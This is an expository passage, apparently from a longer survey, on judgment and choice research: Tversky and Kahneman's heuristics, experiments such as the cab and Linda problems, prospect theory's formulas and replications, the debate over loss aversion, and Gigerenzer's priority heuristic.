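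Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, set out the theory that replaced the view of people as cautious Bayesians. They argued that people judge a probability by doing something easier, such as judging a resemblance. These heuristics usually work but sometimes cause large errors. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. Nearer objects usually look sharper, but on a very clear day a hilltop seems closer than it is.

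Their experiments used cases where the heuristic and Bayes' rule give different answers, since a case where both give the same answer can't show which one a person is using. This method produces many errors but doesn't measure how often people make them in ordinary life. In a 2005 review, the psychologist Craig McKenzie cites Lola Lopes's complaint that the famous 1974 version of the paper called the heuristics "usually effective" but illustrated only their failures.

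### Representativeness

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge the probability that something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. For example, a meek, orderly man seems more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, even though there are far more farmers. Resemblance does not depend on how common a class is, so the theory predicts that people will neglect base rates.

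To test this, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively. If the first group's answer was right, the sketches had moved the odds of an engineer from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The same sketches should have moved the second group's odds from 7:3 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%.

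When people had no sketch, they used the base rates correctly and answered 70% or 30%, depending on their group. But when they read a sketch of "Dick", written to fit an engineer and a lawyer equally well, both groups said 50%. According to Benjamin, later experiments did not always find that people ignored the base rates completely after a useless description. With informative descriptions, people usually give the base rate some weight, but too little.

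### The cab problem

Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem has no personality sketches and states every number. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, because the witness is four times as likely to say "blue" when the cab is blue as when it is green. So

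odds of blue = 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17,

which is a probability of 12/29, or 0.41. Counting cabs gives the same answer. If each of 100 cabs passed the witness once, he would be expected to describe them like this:

| | Witness says "blue" | Witness says "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cabs | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Green cabs | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

He says "blue" 29 times, and in 17 of those cases the cab is green. So the cab is probably green even though he says it is blue.

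The usual answer is 0.80. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates in 1980, 36% answered exactly 0.80, and only about 10% came close to 0.41. But many more people used the base rate when the story changed slightly, even though the arithmetic stayed the same. They did so if the problem said that 85% of cab *accidents* involved green cabs, because this suggests that green cabs are driven worse. They also did so if the witness had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom, which 80% of blue cabs and 20% of green cabs carried. Bar-Hillel concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the particular case. Because a percentage doesn't resemble a cab, her explanation fits the cab problem better than representativeness does.

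Michael Birnbaum objected in 1983 that 0.41 is not the only reasonable answer. It is correct only if the witness errs at the same rates in the street as in the court's test, where the two colours were equally common. But a witness who knows that most cabs are green might say "blue" only when he is very sure. Suppose he recognises only 6 of the 15 blue cabs, but mistakes only 2 of the 85 green ones for blue. When he says "blue", he is right six times out of eight. According to McKenzie, Birnbaum calculated a figure of 0.82 for a witness who makes as few mistakes as possible. Few people who answered 0.80 can have reasoned this way, and the objection does not explain why the intercom changed their answers. Still, it weakens the cab problem as evidence that people make a plain mistake.

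### Small samples and the gambler's fallacy

Resemblance does not depend on sample size either. Tversky and Kahneman described a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said the two would be about the same, and the rest were evenly split between the two hospitals. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples. Offering a $1 bonus for the right answer did not improve the answers.

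Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar error among research psychologists. In one question, an experiment on 15 people gave a statistically significant result, and a second on 15 more gave a weaker, nonsignificant result in the same direction. Most of the psychologists called the second experiment a failure to replicate, although it supports the first. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by a belief in the "law of small numbers", that even a small sample should look like the population it comes from. Michael Oakes later found that psychologists made similar mistakes with larger samples, so part of the problem was probably that they misunderstood statistical significance.

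The same belief can produce the gambler's fallacy, the idea that black is due after a run of reds at roulette. People expect even a short series of spins to contain about as many reds as blacks, so after several reds they expect a black to restore the balance. But earlier spins don't affect later ones. A run of reds becomes a smaller share of the total as more spins follow, without any extra blacks to cancel it.

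The gambler's fallacy is real but less common than its fame suggests. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked a representative sample of Germans for the chance of heads after the tosses TTTHTHHH. Of the respondents, 60% gave the correct answer of 50%, 21% gave a lower figure and 9% a higher one. In incentivised experiments by Benjamin, Don Moore and Matthew Rabin, people put the chance of heads after nine heads in a row at between 32% and 37% on average. Danish lottery players placed about 2% fewer bets on numbers that had won the week before.

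People who predict by resemblance also fail to expect regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. In Tversky and Kahneman's example from pilot training, a trainee who flies a manoeuvre unusually well will probably do worse next time, and one who flies it badly will probably do better, whatever the instructor says. Because instructors praise good flights and criticise bad ones, they come to believe that praise does harm and criticism helps.

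### Availability

Availability is the heuristic of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is often a good guide, since examples of common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then said whether it had contained more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists and the women in others, and each time people wrongly said that the more famous sex was more numerous. In another experiment, most people judged that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter. People made the same mistake even when they were paid for accuracy.

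A later version shows that the error can break the laws of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would expect in four pages of a novel. The typical estimate was 13.4. Other people gave a typical estimate of 4.7 for seven-letter words with *n* as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter, so there cannot be fewer words of the second kind.

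Availability could also explain people's mistakes about risk. Many believe that more people die from homicide than from diabetes, although the opposite is true. In one study, newspapers ran three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, even though disease killed 100 times as many people.

### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a third heuristic, in which people often estimate a number by starting from whatever value is at hand, called the anchor, and adjusting it too little. In their best-known experiment on anchoring, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce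 the effect.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few steps give a larger number in descending order, so those students had a higher anchor. Both groups adjusted far too little from their partial results, since the correct answer is 40,320.

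The same process could explain why people trust long plans too much. Most people preferred betting that they would draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles to betting that they would draw one red marble from a bag with 50%. The run of seven is the worse bet, because its probability is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If people start from 0.9 and adjust too little, they will overestimate the chance that a project succeeds when it needs seven likely things to go right. They will also underestimate the risk that at least one part of a complicated machine fails.

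Anchoring has held up well in later experiments, though the effect depends heavily on the anchor. In 2014, Richard Klein and a large international team put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than in the original study. But their anchors were true statements, such as that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, which a sensible person might treat as hints, whereas a number from a random wheel gives no hint. Arbitrary numbers seem to affect prices less reliably. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect than the original.

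### Linda

The clearest case against Bayesian rationality came in 1983, because it doesn't depend on likelihood ratios or assumptions about witnesses. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

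They again explained the result by representativeness. They had asked 88 other students to rank groups by how closely Linda resembled their typical member, and 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit Linda better but makes it less likely to be true.

Some people may read "Linda is a bank teller" as meaning that she is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", a majority still made the error. Others may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes a version in which 60 people chose which statement to bet $10 on, and the error rate fell to 56%.

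Later researchers agree that the fallacy exists but disagree about how common it is. Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson reviewed evidence in 2004 that it persists when people bet on their answers and when the question is reworded in several ways, including to ask about frequencies. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found far fewer errors when people had an incentive to answer correctly, and fewer still when they could work in teams. The 85% figure describes students answering alone with nothing at stake, so it doesn't show how many people would make such a mistake in an important decision.

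### Experts

Statistical training removes some of these errors but not others. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who know statistics avoid the gambler's fallacy in its simple form, but still neglect base rates when they answer by intuition. In the 1983 study, they tested students with no statistics, students with some, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. On average, all three groups ranked the conjunction as more likely than its less likely part. Most doctors made the same error about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, ranking a combination of a common and a rare symptom as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

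Benjamin describes similar results in other professions. In Erling Eide's experiments, law students neglected the base rate in the cab problem about as much as other students. School psychologists who judged whether children had a learning disability became more confident but less accurate when they received personal details as well as base rates.

These tests used written questions, and professionals may do better at work, where they can look things up and get feedback. But Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found signs of the gambler's fallacy in real decisions. An American asylum judge who had approved one case was up to 3.3% more likely to reject the next, even though the strength of successive cases seemed unrelated. The judges may have felt that another approval so soon was unlikely to be right. The researchers could not rule out that an ordinary case instead looked weaker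 after a strong one.

### Underusing evidence and base rates at once

Edwards's students gave too little weight to the evidence, while people who answered the cab problem seemed to give it too much. These findings are compatible, because Bayes' rule has two inputs and people can underuse both. Benjamin writes this by adding a second exponent, *d*, to Edwards's formula:

odds after the evidence = (odds before the evidence)^*d* × (likelihood ratio)^*c*

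In the example with twelve chips, the starting odds are even, so *d* has no effect and a low *c* makes people too cautious. In the cab problem the starting odds are 15 to 85, so a low *d* makes people believe the witness too readily. If both exponents are 0.4, the formula gives 0.80 for the chips, where the right answer is 0.97, and 0.47 for the cab, where it is 0.41. The same person can therefore be too cautious about the chips and too trusting of the witness.

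This does not fully explain the cab problem. If the two exponents are equal, the formula can only move the correct answer, 0.41, towards 0.5, so it cannot produce 0.80. People who say 0.80 must give the base rate much less weight than the witness, or none.

An experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, published in 1992, shows both errors in the same people. There were two hypotheses, A and B. Under A, each observation had a 60% chance of favouring A, and under B it had a 40% chance. The researchers said that A had a 90% chance of being true and then reported ten observations:

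| Observations favouring A | Median answer | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 6 of 10 | 70% | 95% |
| 7 of 10 | 85% | 98% |

When seven of ten observations supported A, people should have become more confident in A, but they became less confident. When five of ten did, their confidence should not have changed, but it fell by a third. They seem to have judged mainly by how the sample looked and then corrected a little for everything else.

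Sample size also had too little effect. Griffin and Tversky showed people samples in which 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 6 of 9 or 10 of 17 observations favoured one hypothesis. In each sample, three more observations favoured the hypothesis than opposed it, so all four were equally strong evidence. People drew conclusions that were too strong from the two smaller samples and too weak from the two larger ones, where the proportion was less striking. Benjamin later pooled many experiments of this kind and found that people usually update too little even from small samples. The main exceptions occur when the evidence is very weak, as Edwards had already noticed, or when it contradicts an extreme base rate.

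### Are the heuristics more than labels?

Gerd Gigerenzer wrote in 1996 that the heuristics "at once explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has said when or how people will use each one, and too much because one of them will fit almost any result after the event. Representativeness, for example, can explain why people expect tails after four heads, since a mixed sequence is more representative of a fair coin. It can also explain why they expect a basketball player who has scored four times to score again (the belief in a "hot hand"), since four in a row is not representative of chance.

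Tversky and Kahneman had already answered part of this objection. Representativeness is not just another name for judged probability if researchers measure it separately, and they did so by having 88 students rank how closely Linda resembled each group. But their own data also support Gigerenzer. Most students said it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to be divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, yet 83% of another group correctly said that more actresses voted Democratic. This second group did not judge frequency by representativeness, and the theory doesn't explain why people would use the heuristic for Linda but not here.

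A stronger reply is to state the heuristic mathematically, as Rabin did for the law of small numbers in 2002. In his model, a person knows that each coin toss has a 50% chance of heads, but treats the tosses as draws without replacement from a small urn. If the urn holds five heads and five tails, the person thinks the chance of another head is 4/9 after one head and 3/8 after two, which is the gambler's fallacy.

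The model also makes a prediction that Rabin did not build in. Suppose that an average fund manager beats the market in half of all years and a good one in 70%. Two successful years in a row are really 0.49/0.25, or 1.96, times as probable for the good manager. With an urn of ten, the believer calculates

(7/10 × 6/9) ÷ (5/10 × 4/9) = 2.1

and so is too quick to credit the manager with skill. Experiments mostly contradict this prediction, since people tend to learn too little from small samples. Another test went against the model too. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked about coin tosses picked from random places in a very long sequence. After five heads at scattered places, people gave the next random toss a 41% chance of heads, almost the same as the 39% they gave after five in a row. Rabin's urn predicts no such effect for scattered tosses. In fact no model with consistent beliefs can produce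 it.

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave representativeness a definition in 2010. In their model, a trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group, and people think mostly of the representative cases. This explains why people picture Floridians as old. About 17% of Florida's residents are 65 or over, compared with 13% of all Americans, so old people are over-represented there even though they are a small minority. The model can also produce the Linda error. If "bank teller" brings to mind only tellers who are not feminists, people forget the feminist tellers when they judge the probability that Linda is a teller. However, the researcher has to choose the comparison group, and the model explains little about the cab problem, where nobody needs to remember anything.

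So formalisation has only partly answered the charge of vagueness. It has turned some of the heuristics into claims that experiments can refute, and some experiments have refuted them. But each model covers only a few of the errors, and none predicts in general which heuristic a person will use. These gaps matter less for the claim by Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein that the evidence contradicts Bayesian rationality, because the answers to the hospital and Linda problems are wrong whatever process produced them. They are a bigger problem for someone designing a pension form who wants to know in advance which mistake its readers will make.

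## 1979–1992: Prospect theory, and how it has been tested since

Representativeness and the other heuristics of the early 1970s concern how people judge probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky also wanted to explain how people choose when they already know the probabilities, as in Allais's lotteries. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary gambles, and proposed a theory to replace expected utility as a description of choice. Most of the sums were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about a typical family's monthly income.

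### Gains and losses instead of wealth

Bernoulli assumed that people care about how much they will own in the end. Two of the 1979 problems tested this. In one, people imagined they had just received 1,000, then chose between gaining 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. In the other, a different group imagined they had received 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both problems offer a choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. But 84% of the first group took the certain option, and 69% of the second group gambled.

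Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now but can shift with the wording of a problem. The value function gives the worth of each gain or loss. It flattens as gains and losses grow, because the difference between 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200. A loss of 1,000 is therefore less than twice as bad as a loss of 500, which makes a 50% chance of losing 1,000 more attractive than a sure loss of 500. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

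Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function a formula:

v(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*

v(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*

The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and certain amounts. The 2.25 means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. When asked how large a win would persuade them to accept an even chance of losing $100, the students gave a median answer of $202. The formulas summarize such answers only roughly, since the median parameters and the probability weights below imply about $274 for this bet.

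### Probability weighting

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 formula for gains is

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

For losses the form is the same, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. If the exponent were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With 0.61, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little:

| Probability of a gain | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
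|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |

The weight changes fastest near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. This difference produces Allais's pattern.

Together, the value function and the weights predict four attitudes to risk, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of them. The median student treated the following gambles as equal to these certain amounts:

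| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100, otherwise nothing | win $14 | win $78 |
| Lose $100, otherwise nothing | lose $8 | lose $84 |

On average, the 5% gambles are worth $5 and the 95% gambles $95. The students valued the small chance of winning at almost three times its average value, as buyers of lottery tickets do. They would have paid more than $5 to avoid the small chance of losing, as buyers of insurance do. They were cautious when a gain was probable and preferred to gamble when a loss was probable.

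Larger payments do not remove the overweighting of small chances. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran a similar experiment with students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still priced a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average value. People tend to set selling prices higher than the values their choices imply, so this result probably overstates the effect a little. Some economists now attribute such prices to the difficulty of the calculation rather than to attitudes to risk.

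### Why the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities

The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which can make a worse gamble look better. For example, a ticket with ten separate 1% chances, of $90, $91 and so on up to $99, is worse than a 10% chance of $100, because the total chance of a prize is the same and every prize is smaller. But if each 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, the ten together have 0.55, against 0.186 for the single 10% chance, so the ticket looks almost three times as good. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this result by assuming that people notice and discard plainly worse options before they weigh anything. They also limited the theory to gambles with at most two prizes.

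The 1992 version uses a solution that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The weight of a prize is w(the chance of winning at least that much) minus w(the chance of winning more). The ten weights on the ticket then add up to w(10%), or 0.186, so the ticket is worth less than the single chance of $100. The same rule applies to losses, starting from the worst. This method handles any number of outcomes, and it never ranks a gamble above one that is at least as good in every case and better in some.

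Real people do sometimes make that mistake when it is hard to see. Michael Birnbaum, who had criticised the cab problem, offered students these two gambles:

| Tickets | 1–85 | 86–90 | 91–95 | 96–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| Second gamble | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

The first gamble is never worse than the second, but the students saw only the chance of each prize. The first appeared as 90% for $96, 5% for $14 and 5% for $12, and the second as 85% for $96, 5% for $90 and 10% for $12. About 70% chose the second. The 1992 theory cannot predict this with any choice of parameters, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that it generally cannot predict such choices when people don't see that one gamble is never worse.

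### The 1979 choices worked through

Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem used modest sums. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain 2,400. The same people also chose between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, and 83% took the 33% chance of 2,500. Overall, 61% made both majority choices, a combination that violates expected utility theory.

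It is easiest to measure everything in units of v(2,400), so that the certain 2,400 is worth 1. The larger prize is then worth (2,500/2,400)^0.88, or 1.037. The weights are w(0.33) = 0.334 for the larger prize and w(0.99) − w(0.33) = 0.912 − 0.334 for the middle one. So the gamble is worth

0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 ≈ 0.924,

which is less than 1. The 1% chance of nothing has taken 0.088 of the total weight, almost nine times its probability. In the second choice, the larger prize is worth 0.334 × 1.037 ≈ 0.346 and the smaller one w(0.34) ≈ 0.339. The theory therefore yields both majority choices, with parameters that came from different people thirteen years later. But the second margin is tiny although 83% of people were on one side of it, so the formulas predict the direction of a choice much better than its strength.

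The same parameters fail on Allais's own lotteries. Five million is worth 5^0.88, or 4.12 times as much as one million, and the gamble comes to

0.186 × 4.12 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 ≈ 1.49

against 1 for the certain million. The formulas predict that people will take the gamble in both of Allais's choices, as someone who maximises expected utility might. To produce the Allais pattern, five million would have to be worth less than about 1.47 times one million. That is plausible for millions, but the students in 1992 chose among sums of no more than $400, and one exponent cannot describe both ranges.

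### Replication in nineteen countries

In the 1979 study, each group had between 64 and 141 members. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with sums adjusted to local incomes. In the pooled data, 94% of the problems produced the 1979 result, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems that the theory relies on. Within individual countries, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals.

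The reflection effect, a reversal of preferences between gains and losses, replicated least consistently. In 1979, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. Ruggeri and colleagues found this reversal in only 73% of their tests across countries and problems, while all the other effects appeared in every country.

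They also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices, against about 44% for expected utility. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. Two problems with two options each allow four combinations of answers, and expected utility usually permits two of them, while prospect theory permits those two and one more. The better evidence is that 47% of the pairs fell into the one combination that only prospect theory allows, and about 9% into the one that neither theory allows, whereas random answers would put 25% in each.

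### Thousands of choice problems

Kahneman and Tversky picked problems on which expected utility would fail. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested the theories on a much wider range of 9,831 problems. They used a neural network, a computer model that learns from examples, to find the best shapes of the utility and weighting functions for each theory, rather than fixing them in advance. They then tested the network on problems that were not used to train it.

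The best version of expected utility predicted the option that most people chose in 81.4% of problems, and the best version of prospect theory did so in 82.3%. The two theories presumably predict the same option in most of the problems. Overweighting of small probabilities also appeared in the network's results, but it was much weaker than in earlier studies.

An unrestricted network reached 84.8%. It did better because the value it gave one gamble could depend on what the other offered, which neither theory allows. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that uses one of two utility functions, only one of them loss averse, and one of two weighting functions, only one of them curved, depending on both gambles. It reached 84.2%. So loss aversion and probability weighting describe people's choices in some kinds of problem and not in others. None of 21 other published theories beat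 prospect theory.

### The dispute over loss aversion

None of the 1979 gambles that Ruggeri's team repeated combined a possible gain with a possible loss, so the successful replication did not test loss aversion. Loss aversion matters to economics because of an argument that Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. Under expected utility, the next $110 must then be worth no more to them than the last $100 they own. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same applies to each further $210, so by the time the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

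Expected utility can't explain why people refuse small favourable bets, because refusing them would imply more caution about large bets than anyone has. Loss aversion can, because it treats each bet as a gain or loss from a person's present position, so refusing one implies nothing about how they value wealth. It would also explain the endowment effect, the tendency to want more for something you own than you would pay to get it. In an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people given a mug wanted about $7 for it, while people without one would pay about $3.

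Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Gal had argued earlier that many of the experiments confuse loss aversion with inertia, since a person who refuses a bet or keeps a mug is also doing nothing. In his Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, he adds that people do not rate the pain of losing $10 as stronger than the pleasure of gaining it, and that consumers react no more to price rises than to price cuts. He accepts that large losses hurt more, and that fearing them is rational if, for example, losing $10,000 would mean losing one's home while gaining $10,000 would buy an extra holiday. He is right, and diminishing utility of wealth explains why. The disagreement is therefore about small losses, which Rabin's argument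 concerns.

Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their message worthwhile. According to the blog beoutlines (2019), they thought the strongest evidence for loss aversion was that people refuse risky bets that are very favourable on average. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also called *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argued that a person's present situation is not always a neutral reference point, and that people may measure an outcome from several points at once. Someone with a painful illness may count staying the same as a loss.

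Estimates of loss aversion vary with the people studied and the method used. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.96, close to the 1992 estimate of 2.25. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) compares this with two smaller reviews, which found about 1.5 to 1.7 for consumers' choices between brands and 1.31 for gambles. Many of these studies used students. In three surveys of representative samples of Americans, totaling about 3,000 people, around half accepted gambles that lose money on average.

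The list of gambles also affects how loss-averse people appear. Researchers often offer gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, for example, so a $15 loss is one of the largest on the list and a $15 gain is one of the smaller ones. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that loss aversion disappears when the two ranges are equal, and reverses when the losses range more widely than the gains.

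Mrkva and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, defended loss aversion with five samples totalling 17,720 people. It was weaker among people with more knowledge and experience, but present at every level. Car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy, but not about comfort. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, Dana Zeif and Eldad Yechiam replicated these findings with the original procedure. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

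Thaler and the economist Alex Imas are more confident about the early findings as a group. For their 2025 edition of *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler's 1992 book of anomalies, they repeated the main experiment of each chapter. *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two, reports that essentially all of the anomalies held, including the endowment effect. In an interview with Graci, *Behavioral Economics, Then and Now*, Imas says that researchers have since found the effect among house sellers and options traders, but that some anomalies reverse in other contexts. The two also conceded in their talk that nobody yet understands why loss aversion varies so much. Owners still ask for more when the mug experiment is repeated, but the result doesn't show whether loss aversion or inertia is the reason. Loss aversion is well established for large losses and common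 for smaller ones, but the estimate of 2.25 isn't universal, and a tax office can't assume that a letter about losing a refund will work better than one about gaining it.

### The priority heuristic

Some of prospect theory's critics rejected its basic structure, in which people weigh every outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed that people compare one feature at a time and stop as soon as a difference is large enough. For gains the steps are:

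1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. If not, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely.
3. If not, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

The steps are the same for losses, with losses in place of gains. The tenth is a round figure that people might use because they count in tens, and the researchers did not fit it to the data.

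In Kahneman and Tversky's first choice, the worst outcomes are 2,400 and nothing, which differ by far more than 250, so the person takes the certain 2,400. In the second choice, both worst outcomes are nothing, and their probabilities, 67% and 66%, are too close to decide the choice, so the person compares the top prizes and takes the chance of 2,500. The rule also correctly predicts the choices in Allais's problems with millions, while prospect theory with its median parameters does not. Brandstätter and his co-authors reported that the rule predicted the majority choice in all 14 of the 1979 problems they tested. In a collection of 260 problems it predicted 87% of majority choices, more than prospect theory or any other rival they tried. People also took longer over choices in which the rule needs more steps.

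However, the rule can lead to circular preferences. A person who followed it would choose a 20% chance of $100 over a 29% chance of $99, because the worst outcome of both is nothing, the probabilities of that outcome differ by only nine points, and $100 is more than $99. The same person would choose the 29% chance of $99 over a 38% chance of $98, but the 38% chance of $98 over the 20% chance of $100. The rule's inventors limited it to difficult choices, in which neither gamble is worth more than about twice as much as the other on average. These three gambles are worth $20, about $29 and about $37 on average, so every pair is within that limit.

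Birnbaum objected in 2008 that Brandstätter and colleagues had tested prospect theory with parameters from other studies. When he estimated the parameters from the data, prospect theory also fitted all of the 1979 choices. Across five sets of data, it matched the heuristic on two and beat it on three. Adjustable parameters give a theory an advantage in such comparisons, so he also devised tests that do not depend on them. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5, another pays $55 or $20, and the chance of the larger prize is the same in both. The worst outcomes differ by $15, which is more than a tenth of $95, so the heuristic always picks the second gamble, even when the chance of the larger prize is 95% and the first gamble is worth about $90 on average against $53. In tests of this kind, Birnbaum found that people change their choice as the probability rises, and that few of them prefer A to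 B, B to C, and C to A.

Evidence about how people look at gambles also went against the heuristic. In 2008 Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen hid the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded the order in which people opened them. Someone using the heuristic would mostly compare the same feature across the two gambles. Instead, people often moved between a prize and its probability, as they would if they were weighting the prize by its probability.

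### Is prospect theory only a repair?

In *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), Gigerenzer and the economist Nathan Berg argued more broadly that prospect theory keeps the structure of expected utility theory and adds functions whenever the evidence contradicts it. The 1992 version has five adjustable numbers (two exponents for value, two for probability and the loss-aversion coefficient), and a theory with more adjustable numbers fits more data whether or not it is true. They also pointed out that people do not calculate decision weights any more than they calculate expected utilities. Behavioural economists had criticised economics for its unrealistic picture of the mind, then relied on the same "as if" defence as Friedman.

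Berg and Gigerenzer's charge is weak as a claim about prediction. Tversky and Kahneman made predictions that Bernoulli's theory did not, such as the four attitudes to risk, and experiments in many countries have mostly confirmed them. Peterson and his colleagues scored every theory on new problems, so extra parameters gave no automatic advantage, and prospect theory still came out slightly ahead. The small lead does support Berg and Gigerenzer, because it means the repairs change few predictions outside the problems that inspired them.

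The charge about process is much stronger, and Tversky and Kahneman largely conceded it. They wrote that people simplify complex problems with various heuristics, which are hard to formalise because they depend on the wording and the setting. They called theories of choice "at best approximate and incomplete". Peterson's successful mixture of functions resembles Gigerenzer's toolkit in that people seem to treat different problems differently, but each function in the mixture still multiplies values by weights and adds them up.

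Tversky and Kahneman meant their theory to describe how people choose, and they kept expected utility as their standard of rational choice. By that standard, taking the certain 2,400 and then the chance of 2,500 is inconsistent, even if the formulas predict both choices. Gigerenzer disputed both the standard and the formulas, starting with the probability problems.

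## 1991–2007: The dispute over frequencies and what counts as an error

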